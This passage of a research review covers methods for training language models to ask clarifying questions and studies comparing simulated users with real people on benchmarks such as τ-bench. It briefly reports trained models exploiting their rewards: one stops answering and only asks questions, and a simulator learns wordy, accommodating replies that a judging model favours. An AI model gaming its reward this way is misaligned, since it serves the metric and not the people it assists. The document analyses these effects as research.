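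2. The model in training, Mistral 7B, sees only the request. It holds ten conversations of up to three turns with another model that plays the person.
3. The program keeps the conversation that makes the ideal reply most probable, as judged by the original Mistral 7B.
4. Mistral 7B learns to imitate the questions in that conversation and its own final reply, and the process repeats.

After two rounds, GPT-4 rated the trained model's replies above the original's for 72 per cent of requests. But much of this improvement came from using the answers to its questions better. When the original model wrote replies based on the trained model's conversations, its win rate was at most 57 per cent, and it fell to 50 per cent after a third round. Training also had to include the final reply, because without it the model stopped answering and only asked questions.

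The method doesn't penalize questions, and the program sets each conversation's length at random, so the model can't learn when to stop.

In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) create good training examples without searching for them. They start with a complete profile of someone's taste in films and have a language model sort it from general to specific and write a question about each part. Then they remove the parts one at a time, most specific first. They might remove the person's view of animated musicals, then their favourite directors, and finally their favourite genres. Each removal provides a training example, in which the model is given what is left of the profile and must produce the question that would recover the part just removed. Learning to reverse the removals teaches the model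 to ask about genres first and work towards the details.

The researchers then had the trained model, Gemma 7B, ask a simulated user up to ten questions, but they didn't test it with people. The profile the model put together overlapped with the true one by 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.40 before training.

It often makes sense to start with general questions, just as "Is it a mammal?" is a better first question than "Is it a cat?" But the method rewards the model for completing the user's profile rather than for choosing a film. The model therefore learns to ask about animated musicals even when all the available films are thrillers and the answer can't affect the choice.

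### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

Zhang and colleagues trained a model to choose between asking and answering by simulating the next exchange. They used questions typed into Google for which several annotators had given different answers, and treated each answer as a different user. For each one, a model wrote six clarifying questions and one direct answer. Every simulated user replied to each clarifying question, and the model then answered that user. A clarifying question's score was the share of users who then got the answer they expected, and the direct answer's score was the share it satisfied without a clarifying question. The model then learned to prefer whichever scored higher, with ties going to the direct answer.

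In the flight example, booking A satisfies 60 per cent of users and asking first satisfies all of them, so asking is now preferred. But the rule about ties is the only thing that counts against asking. If a direct answer suits six users in ten and a question leads to the right answer for seven, asking is still preferred, even though all ten have to reply and only one is better off.

The results for Llama 2, on 1,960 test questions, were:

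| Version | Questions asked per request | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers at once | 0 | 21.1 |
| Decides whether to ask | 0.56 | 24.3 |
| Asks in the same share of cases, chosen at random | 0.56 | 23.4 |
| Always asks | 1 | 32.8 |

The model that chose when to ask did only 0.9 points better than random timing. It also gained less per question than the model that always asked, so training had taught the models to ask useful questions but had taught them little about when to ask.

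Some of the benefit of asking may also be an artefact of the simulation. The simulated user is given the answer, and although the program removed replies that contained it, others could still hint at it. A person who asks a factual question doesn't know the answer and can't give such hints. Always asking raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3 even on questions with only one meaning. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that clarifying questions help models recall answers in general.

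### Rewarding the whole conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, looked further ahead. For each possible reply, a simulated user and the model continue the conversation for a few turns, several times over. The reply's reward is the average of

task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

The tokens are those the user has to read and write, λ is the penalty for each, and a language model scores interactivity from 0 to 1. If λ were 0.0005, the penalty would reach its limit at 2,000 tokens, and further tokens would add no penalty. The interactivity term also rewards the model for being engaging, whether or not this improves the result.

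Trained in this way, Llama 3.1 8B solved 16.5 per cent of a set of hard maths problems with simulated users, compared with 11.0 per cent before training and 12.5 per cent when prompted to ask questions. It also wrote 2,370 tokens per conversation, down from 3,400. Its interactivity score when helping to write documents rose from 46 to 92 out of 100, but interactivity was part of what the training directly rewarded.

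A comparison on the document task supports the idea that short-sighted rewards are harmful. Wu and colleagues also trained versions on the immediate value of each reply, including one that used the same three terms as the formula. The versions trained on longer-term value wrote better documents with fewer tokens. In a study of 201 people writing documents with an assistant, those with the trained model were 17.6 per cent more satisfied and took 10.4 per cent less time.

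Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, instead scored complete conversations. They built eight environments with simulated users, including the travel planning task from UserBench, a guessing game and a persuasion task. Each turn earns a reward *r* if it makes progress, for example by revealing a preference. The model has several conversations about the same request, and training makes the choices in the higher-scoring ones more likely. One way to score a conversation is

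r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. This charges for questions indirectly, because a wasted question delays everything that follows. If γ is 0.8, it reduces the value of all later progress by a fifth. But a wasted question after the last useful one costs nothing.

Qian and colleagues found that scoring conversations this way made them more efficient than simply adding up the rewards, and that the scoring method mattered more than how they divided credit among the turns. They also found that models soon stopped improving unless they first learned to imitate example conversations, presumably because a model that rarely asks a good question gives the training little to reinforce.

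### Users who lose patience

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained an assistant for users who can stop answering at any time, and tested it with people. The assistant helps someone describe a picture for an image generator. The researchers split detailed descriptions of photographs into separate facts, hid between 1 and 15 facts from each description, and rewrote the rest as a short request. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, could ask a simulated user one question for each hidden fact, and then wrote a full description. Its reward was the share of hidden facts that its description included.

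One version trained with patient users, who answered everything. Another trained with impatient users, who stopped after a number of answers that the assistant didn't know in advance. If it could ask at most B questions, the chance that the user answered no more than *b* of them was

(b / B)^1.5

If the assistant could ask at most ten questions, about 35 per cent of users would stop within the first five. The researchers expected these early stops to teach the assistant to ask its most valuable questions first.

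With patient simulated users, the untrained model recovered 27.7 per cent of the hidden details, compared with 78.2 per cent for the model trained with patient users and 76.4 per cent for the one trained with impatient users. Little of the improvement came from better guessing. Without asking any questions, the untrained model recovered 14.8 per cent, the patient-trained one 13.6 per cent and the impatient-trained one 18.2 per cent. Asking the same number of questions therefore raised recovery by 13 percentage points before training and by 58 to 65 points after it.

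Training with impatient users had no clear advantage, even when the test users were impatient. The version trained with them recovered 65.9 per cent of the details, compared with 69.1 per cent for the other. This may be because the reward counted every hidden detail equally, so an assistant gained little by asking about the most important ones first.

Neither version learned when to stop asking, because training fixed the number of questions. When the researchers let the models decide, with up to two questions per hidden detail, both stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 points less. The trained models' questions were also 22 to 37 words longer than the untrained model's. When the researchers adjusted for the number of questions and the length of everything both sides wrote, the trained models' advantage in the conversations where they chose when to stop fell from 45–58 points to 6–17.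 This adjustment is probably too strict, because a good question gets a longer answer than one the user can't answer.

The preregistered study compared the untrained model with the patient-trained one. It included 76 people, each of whom completed six rounds, three with each model, for a total of 456. In each round they saw a photograph and wrote a prompt to recreate it. The assistant then asked up to 15 questions, one at a time, and the participant could stop at any point and have the image made. They could earn a $2 bonus for good results, so they had a reason not to stop immediately. The averages per round were:

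| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Seconds | 534 | 440 |
| Gain in the description's similarity to the true one | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.009 | 0.016 |

Each gain is the improvement in similarity from the participant's own first prompt to the final result, on a scale where 1 means identical. The gains are small for both models, perhaps because people's first prompts were already detailed, with a median of 74 words. After adjusting for the photograph and the number of questions, training added 0.034 to the description's similarity (95 per cent confidence interval 0.016 to 0.052) and 0.014 to the image's (0.005 to 0.024). The models did not clearly differ among people who answered at most one question.

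Whether the trained assistant was less of a burden depends on the measure of burden. People answered 43 per cent fewer questions and spent 18 per cent less time, but read and wrote 37 per cent more words. Some of the time saved may have been waiting time, because the trained model used about half as many tokens in total, mainly by reasoning less before it wrote.

It is also unclear why people stopped sooner. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that they felt they had said enough, but they may also have tired of long questions. The researchers didn't ask them how much effort the questions took or how satisfied they were with the result.

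Describing a photograph is also easier than planning a holiday. Participants could look at the photograph throughout, so they never had to work out what they wanted or weigh one preference against another. The study compared the trained model only with the same small model without training, so it doesn't show whether a larger model with a good prompt would have done just as well.

### Paying for effort, and asking the way the user likes

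Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, put an explicit price on questions. Their agent has to find the parts of a program that need changing, or answer a difficult question by searching documents. A language model first makes the request vague, cutting programming requests from an average of 194 words to 11. A simulated user still has the full version. The agent's reward is the sum of three parts:

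- **Task success**, with a maximum of 1.
- **Effort.** A question costs nothing if the full request contains the answer, 0.1 if the user thinks about it but can't answer, and 0.5 if the user would have to do extra work, such as reading code. If every question is easy, the agent gets a bonus of 0.05.
- **Fit to the user's preferences about questions.** One user wants a single question at a time, another only wants multiple choice, and a third wants no questions at all. The agent gets 0.05 for complying and a penalty for not doing so.

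With these penalties, a question that makes the user read code is worthwhile only if it raises expected success by more than 0.5. The researchers chose these values by trial and error. In early tests with no penalties or bonuses, the agent asked 4.65 questions per task, of which 51 per cent were good. With penalties alone, it asked 0.81, of which 90 per cent were good. But the number of good questions fell from 2.39 to 0.72, and adding the bonus raised it only to 1.02.

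These are the results for the programming task, all out of 100:

| Agent | Task success | Only easy questions | Fit to preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 36.6 | 13.0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B, untrained | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Trained on success alone | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| Trained without the effort part | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 |
| Trained on all three parts | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

In the second column, giving a wrong solution to a vague request without asking also counts against an agent, since the user then has to find and fix the mistake. Training on success alone produced an equally capable agent that was much less considerate. Adding the other two parts reduced success by only half a point. The fully trained agent also learned when it needed to ask. It asked something in every vague programming task, up from half, but seldom when the request was precise. It also did better on eight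 preferences it wasn't trained on, such as asking in Italian.

In a study with 33 people who had programming experience, the trained agent got an average rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the untrained one and 3.79 for GPT-5. People said it asked about the right number of questions in 79 per cent of sessions. But they reported more high-effort questions than with the other agents, and some complained that its questions were generic or excessive, or that it kept repeating itself when they didn't have the details it asked for. Evidently, the questions that were easy for the simulated user to answer were not always easy for people.

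### Self-play on a bargaining game

All these methods train a model with a simulated user whose behaviour the designers largely control. In self-play, the partner is a copy of the model. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) tried this with GPT-3.5 in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, using a game called Deal or No Deal. Two players divide a few books, hats and balls, and neither knows what the items are worth to the other. They talk, then each privately submits a claim. If the claims don't fit together, both get nothing.

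In each round of training, the model played 500 games against itself, kept the transcripts with above-average scores and learned to imitate them. The researchers varied how much the players' interests coincided. A player whose own items are worth X, and whose partner's are worth Y, scores

X + λY

Suppose a deal gives Alice items worth 8 to her and Bob items worth 6 to him. If λ is 1, both score 14 and want the same thing. If λ is 0, Alice scores 8 and Bob 6, so they disagree about the split but both prefer this deal to no deal. If λ is −1, Alice scores 2 and Bob −2, so Bob would be better off refusing.

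After up to ten rounds, the researchers tested the first two versions in 1,175 games with people:

| Players' interests | Self-play, before | Self-play, after | With people, before | With people, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same (λ = 1) | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| Partly opposed (λ = 0) | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |

When interests were fully opposed, the model did not improve against GPT-4, and early trials suggested that it would often fail to reach agreement with people.

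This pattern makes sense because the model mainly learned to finish the game. Training raised the share of self-play games that ended in a deal from 7 per cent to more than 90 per cent. Before training, the model often invented items or contradicted what it had just agreed to. When players' interests overlap, a deal benefits both, so this skill is valuable with any partner. When their interests are opposed, one player loses whatever the other gains, so being good at reaching deals is no advantage. The model also didn't become a better negotiator. When Liao and colleagues counted only the games that ended in a deal, its scores in the partly opposed games with people no longer rose with training.

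An assistant and its user mostly want the same thing, so the cooperative version of the game is the relevant one here. The game had no penalty for long messages, and cooperative conversations became much longer with training as the players told each other exactly what everything was worth. People sometimes didn't read the long messages to the end, and the deal failed. Only 64 per cent of the trained model's cooperative games with people ended in a deal, compared with 91 per cent in self-play. A copy of the model reads every word, so self-play without a length penalty gives the model no reason to be brief.

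### What the training fixes in advance

The methods differ most in how they charge for a question:

| Method | What earns a reward | What a question costs |
|---|---|---|
| Andukuri and colleagues | Making the ideal reply more likely | Nothing, within three turns |
| Montazeralghaem and colleagues | Asking the next question in a set order | Nothing, within ten questions |
| Zhang and colleagues | Users who get the answer they expected | It loses ties |
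| Wu and colleagues | Success and interactivity | A price per token, up to a limit |
| Qian and colleagues | Progress on the task | A delay to later rewards |
| Pranav M R and colleagues | Hidden details recovered | Nothing, but the user may stop |
| Sun and colleagues | Success and fit to preferences | 0, 0.1 or 0.5, depending on effort |
| Liao and colleagues | Points from the deal | Nothing |

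There is good evidence that training improves the questions models ask, but much less evidence that it reduces their number. Untrained models often ask so few questions that training makes them ask more. For example, Sun and colleagues' agent went from 0.5 to 1.2 questions per task after training. The clearest drop in the number of questions came in the image study, where people decided when to stop.

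None of the penalties for asking a question comes from users. In the flight example, an assistant that has learned a penalty of 1 point per question will book without asking once it is 83 per cent sure what the user cares about most. If it is 88 per cent sure that this is time, it books, which yields 9.04 points. For a patient user, whose penalty should be only 0.5, asking would yield 9.26. For a busy user, whose penalty should be 2.5, the same assistant asks too much. When it is 70 per cent sure, it asks, which yields 6.9, although booking would yield 7.6. A program like REVOIR, which works without training, can change the penalty for each conversation, but a trained model keeps acting on the penalty it learned.

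Work by Sun and colleagues suggests a way around this. Their agent is trained with some users who want several questions and others who want none, and it learns to adjust to what each one asks for. Developers could similarly vary the penalty for asking a question and tell the model what it is, so that one model learns to behave well under many penalties. Someone would still have to find out how much a particular user minds being asked a question, and people may be no better at stating this than at saying how much a shorter flight is worth to them.

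## Does success with a simulated user carry over to real people?

Most of the training methods above, and many of the benchmarks, rely on simulated users, which are usually language models prompted with a description of a person and what that person wants. Simulating users costs far less than recruiting people, which matters when a model needs thousands of conversations to learn from. It also makes tests repeatable, because every assistant can face the same users with the same requests. And researchers know exactly what a simulated user wants, because they wrote it down. Viappiani and colleagues had to have students read all 100 listings to find out which home each student liked best, whereas a program could have looked up the answer for simulated students.

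A score with a simulated user is informative about real users only if people would behave in much the same way. Self-play doesn't depend on this assumption when neither copy of the model plays a person. If two copies score low at solving a maze or dividing up books and hats, that shows the models work badly together, whatever people would have done. GPT-3's self-play on trips was a mixed case, because one copy had to play the traveller.

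### Patient, articulate and sure of what they want

To test CLIPR, Hyk and Saisubramanian had Claude Opus 4.6 play a person talking to a robot. In the prompt, they listed the person's preferences, said there were no others, and told the model not to invent any. This keeps the list valid as an answer key, but it also means the simulated user knows everything they want and can say it on request. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) adds that simulated customers of this kind can't decide against the goal, because the designers fix their willingness in advance.

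Prompted simulators also write more than real people do. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) had seven simulators pursue the same tasks as people in 1,000 real chatbot conversations. People wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the six prompted simulators wrote between 309 and 2,102. The simulated users also tended to praise the chatbot more and reveal more about their lives.

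### 451 people in place of the simulator

τ-bench is a widely used test in which an AI agent serves customers of a shop or an airline. A language model normally plays the customer, and a program checks whether the final state of the database is correct. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people in the United States play the customers in all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. They then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

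Their User-Sim Index is the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four compare how simulated and real customers behave: their style, how they give information, how they clarify things, and how they react to errors. The other two compare how often the agent succeeds at each level of difficulty, and how customers rate it afterwards. For a single behaviour, the score is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is how often the simulator does something and H is how often people do it. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 per cent of its messages and people in 15.3 per cent, which gives a score of 48. The best simulator overall, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached an index of 76.0. People compared with other people reached 92.7.

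The low scores mostly reflect too much cooperation from the simulated users. Twenty-nine per cent of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1 per cent of GPT-4o's. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and needed eight turns to finish the task. GPT-4o answered in full sentences and finished in three. In another task, the agent looked up the wrong flight reservation. The person repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and politely suggested what the agent could do next.

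The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8 per cent of the time. It succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate people than with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following the instructions for the role, so a low success rate does not show that a simulator is realistic.

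The 14-point gap depends on a crude measure of success. Participants thought that 71 per cent of the conversations the program marked as failures had succeeded, and that a third of those it marked as successes had succeeded only partly or not at all. Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to screen out conversations in which participants played their role poorly. This probably removed some of the most confusing customers, so the gap with ordinary users could be larger.

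Changing the prompt did not fix the problem. The researchers told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and push back. On 50 tasks, polite messages fell from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to people's 11 per cent. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 per cent, further from people's 6 per cent, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### Errors in both directions

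Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar comparison with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They used 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. To measure difficulty, they first had GPT-4o also play the customer five times in each task. They then picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, so the success rate with simulated customers was 50 per cent by design.

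The overall success rate with American participants, 45.2 per cent, looks close to the rate with simulated customers, but the results differed on particular groups of tasks. People succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time on tasks that had always failed with a simulated customer, and only 39.0 per cent of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60 per cent.

Part of the first difference may be luck. A task with a one-in-five chance of success will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks were probably just hard. Luck is a poor explanation for the second difference. GPT-4o's customers succeeded in 67.8 per cent of all the shopping tasks, so rerunning the tasks at the 60 per cent level should, if anything, have raised their average success rate.

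The simulator also suited some people better than others. These are the results for participants aged 18 to 34, with about 40 people in each group:

| Group | Success rate | Average gap from the simulator, across difficulty levels |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
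| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

Chance could explain the differences in success between countries, but not the difference between the two American groups across all ages. That difference was widest among people over 55, at 52.1 per cent against 33.4. The study recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, so it can't fully separate dialect from other differences between the two groups.

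Among all speakers of Standard American English, the success rate was 50.6 per cent, close to the simulator's 50 per cent. But the average gap across difficulty levels was 11.7 points, and the overall rates were close because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. To detect such errors, *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) also checks whether a simulated user fails in the same cases as the real person, and in the same way.

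The failures also had different causes. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real people. With simulated customers, the agent alone was to blame in 49 per cent of the failures and the customer in 40 per cent. With real people, the agent was to blame in 24 per cent and the customer in 62 per cent. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work on the agent's mistakes and overlook the misunderstandings that cause conversations with real customers to fail.

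### Do simulators flatter assistants?

The first study suggests that they usually do, and the second that it depends on the task. Much of the difference could come from the mix of tasks. Using only the two levels above, suppose the agent always fails on half the tasks with a simulated customer and succeeds 60 per cent of the time on the other half. The simulated success rate is then 30 per cent and the human rate is 34.9, so the simulation slightly understates the agent's success with people. If only a quarter of the tasks are the hardest kind, the simulated rate is 45 per cent and the human rate is 37, so the simulation overstates it.

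Seshadri and colleagues gave each difficulty level equal weight. Zhou and colleagues used the whole benchmark, which has a larger share of tasks that succeed with a simulated customer. So simulators probably overestimate agents' success on a typical mix of tasks and underestimate it on some of the hardest. But the studies also used different agents and measured difficulty differently, so the task mix may not fully explain why their results differ.

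How much a simulated user overstates an agent's success also depends on which model plays the user. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the simulated customer, the agent's success rate on the full set of shopping tasks ranged from 67.0 to 75.9 per cent. In *HAS-Bench* (2026), a similar change moved one agent's pass rate between 26.7 and 40.0 per cent. There is no standard correction for converting a simulated score into a human one.

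### What the biases do to questions and scores

Customer service mostly tests whether an agent can carry out a known request. When the assistant has to learn the user's preferences, each bias can distort both the number of questions and the decision score:

| The simulated user | Measured number of questions | Measured decision score |
|---|---|---|
| States its needs at the start | Too low | Too high, especially for assistants that don't ask |
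| Never tires | Too high, because people would stop sooner | Too high |
| Can answer any question | Too low, because it needs no examples or explanations | Too high, especially for assistants that rely on asking |
| Never changes its mind | Too low | Too high |
| Accepts weak proposals | Too low, because the conversation ends early | Too low, unless acceptance itself counts as success |

In the flight example, an assistant that books immediately scores 6.8, and one that first asks about time or price scores 9.2. If the simulated user states its priority in the opening message, both assistants score 9.2 without asking anything, so the test shows none of the benefit of asking.

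A simulated user's patience has the opposite effect on the count, because it lets an assistant ask more questions than people would put up with. If one in ten of the remaining users gave up at each question, only 39 per cent would answer nine questions, whereas a simulated user that never gives up would answer all nine every time.

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) measured how well assistants serve users who can't answer every question. Its simulated shoppers look for clothes, films or books. After at most five turns, the assistant recommends five items and the shopper picks one. With GPT-5.2 as the assistant, shoppers who could answer any question picked the right item 57.0 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 27.7 per cent when shoppers first needed examples or explanations to form some of their preferences, so assuming expert users roughly doubled the score.

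Saracay and colleagues also asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, such as the neckline and the material. None could answer every question without help. People went on to state a preference 85 per cent of the time after asking to see examples, and 75 per cent of the time after asking for an explanation. The researchers didn't test whether those new preferences would have lasted until the person bought something.

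Testing two assistants with the same simulator doesn't cancel these biases. In the earlier comparison, asking about time or price beat showing both flights only if at least 79 per cent of users could answer. If only 60 per cent of real users can, the assistant that shows both flights is better, but a test with simulated users who can always answer favours the one that asks.

The direction of a bias can also vary between simulators. REVOIR's simulated user, for instance, was harder to please than people.

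### Assistants trained with different simulators

A biased simulator can do more damage in training, because the assistant adapts to it. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (May 2026) tested this by training copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, and changing only the simulated user. The simplest simulator was a language model instructed to play a person. A more elaborate one started from real opening messages and had a personality trait, such as impatience. The third was the same language model fine-tuned on users' messages from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots.

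Two language models scored the simulated conversations, here on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers also tested the assistants with an unfamiliar simulator trained on a separate set of real conversations. Finally, 283 people wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement while comparing two assistants' replies side by side.

| Training partner | Score with the simple role-player | Score with the unfamiliar simulator | Chosen by people over the untrained assistant |
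|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 61.1 | – |
| Simple role-player | 88.5 | 73.0 | 50.6% |
| Role-player with real openings and personalities | 87.6 | 76.8 | not tested |
| Simulator trained on real users | 88.7 | 82.8 | 58.1% |

Training with the simple role-player raised the assistant's score by 20 points in tests with that role-player and by 12 with the unfamiliar simulator, but made no detectable difference in tests with people. In direct comparisons, people also preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic simulator to the one trained with the role-player 57.3 per cent of the time, a clear but modest advantage.

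A larger model seems to make a better simulated user only if it learns from real users. Replacing the role-player's 14-billion-parameter model with a newer 32-billion-parameter one changed the trained assistant's results on a benchmark of real requests by no more than chance could explain. Enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 7 to 32 billion parameters, however, raised the rate at which the assistant trained with it beat the untrained one from 68 to 75 per cent.

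This study can't show which simulator trains an assistant to ask better questions. After each comparison, the conversation continued from the reply the person had chosen, and both assistants saw it. If one assistant asked a useful question, both could use the answer to improve their later replies, while the person judged the question itself as a single reply.

Training with prompted users can still be useful. CollabLLM and the image assistant were both trained this way and did better with real people. Both used different rewards and larger assistants than Suh and colleagues did. A prompted user may be good enough when the reward measures something that people also care about.

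### Building a better simulated user

Learning from real conversations makes simulated users much more convincing. Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, trained very small models on chats between a telecoms company and its customers. In blind comparisons, 16 volunteers rated the best model's conversations almost as realistic as real ones (1,103 against 1,111 on a scale like the one used for chess players). GPT-4o mini, which was prompted but not trained on these chats, scored 845.

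But a classifier could tell the best model's conversations from real ones 97.7 per cent of the time. Each conversation may look plausible even though the whole set repeats one phrase too often or includes too few of some kinds of customer. For the same reason, we can conclude less from *SWE-Together* (2026), in which annotators mistook simulated programmers for real ones in 46 per cent of pairs, close to chance.

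The training goal also matters. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a model in two ways to continue everyday conversations. When they rewarded it for predicting the words people had used, two annotators preferred its reply to the real one 47 to 50 per cent of the time, up from 37 per cent before training. When they rewarded replies that another language model rated as similar in meaning to the real one, the annotators never preferred the trained model's replies. It had learned to write wordy, overly accommodating replies, which the other model scored highly.

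A simulator that sounds human can still be bad at playing a particular person. UserLM, a model trained on WildChat users, was generally the closest to real behaviour in Liu and colleagues' comparison. Yet in the customer-service study its index was 62.0, below GPT-4o's 71.2, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. This is a serious fault when measuring a decision score, because the score depends on the user's answers matching the hidden preferences.

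One solution is to keep the preferences in ordinary code and leave only the wording to a language model. The simulated user in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) has a fixed list of preferences. If the assistant asks about one of them, the program returns it. If the question matches nothing on the list, the program returns an instruction to use best judgment. It also lists any preferences that a proposed solution breaks. Saracay and colleagues also use a program to track which preferences the shopper has formed so far, and it passes only those to the language model that writes the reply.

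This prevents invented answers and makes it harder for the user to reveal everything at once. Errors remain because something still has to work out what the assistant asked. The language model that Saracay and colleagues used for this identified questions correctly 74 per cent of the time. The rules for when a preference emerges are also the designers' guess about how people behave. In *AcCoRD* (2026), for example, a shopper mentions a second choice only after hearing that the first is unavailable, whereas a real shopper might mention both at once or never think of a second.

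Prompted users can also be reliable on simpler tasks. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) checked 312 simulated replies by hand and found only four that were wrong given what the user was supposed to know.

### Testing the test

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, checked whether existing measures of simulator quality would detect a bad simulator. They planted ten faults in a simulator, such as pursuing a different goal, dropping the user's requirements, approving broken work or favouring one agent. Three sets of measures detected five or six faults. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none, so a simulator can resemble people in its politeness and message length and still pursue the wrong goal.

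Their own set of measures detected all ten faults, though they chose both the faults and the measures. The set was much better at detecting that a fault had lowered overall quality than at identifying individual bad conversations. When the threshold let through 5 per cent of the conversations with faults in the user's goal, requirements or manner, the best measure in the set kept only 10 per cent of the sound ones.

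They then compared six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people had built things such as web apps with an agent. No simulator was best on every measure. The one that best reproduced real users' ranking of nine agents had a rank correlation of 0.67, meaning it ordered 30 of the 36 pairs of agents correctly. The simulator that behaved most like the real users as a group had a correlation of 0.44, or 26 pairs. Realistic behaviour evidently does not guarantee useful rankings, so a simulator needs a separate check for each.

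The customer-service study offers some evidence that simulated users can help predict success with real people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared success rates across levels of difficulty and found that rates with customers simulated by GPT-4o differed from those with people by an average of 9.6 points, while rates for separate groups of people differed by 8.1. They recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. However, participants in their study received written goals, as the simulators did, so this kind of check can show that a simulated user is too polite or too patient, but not that it expresses its preferences with too much certainty.
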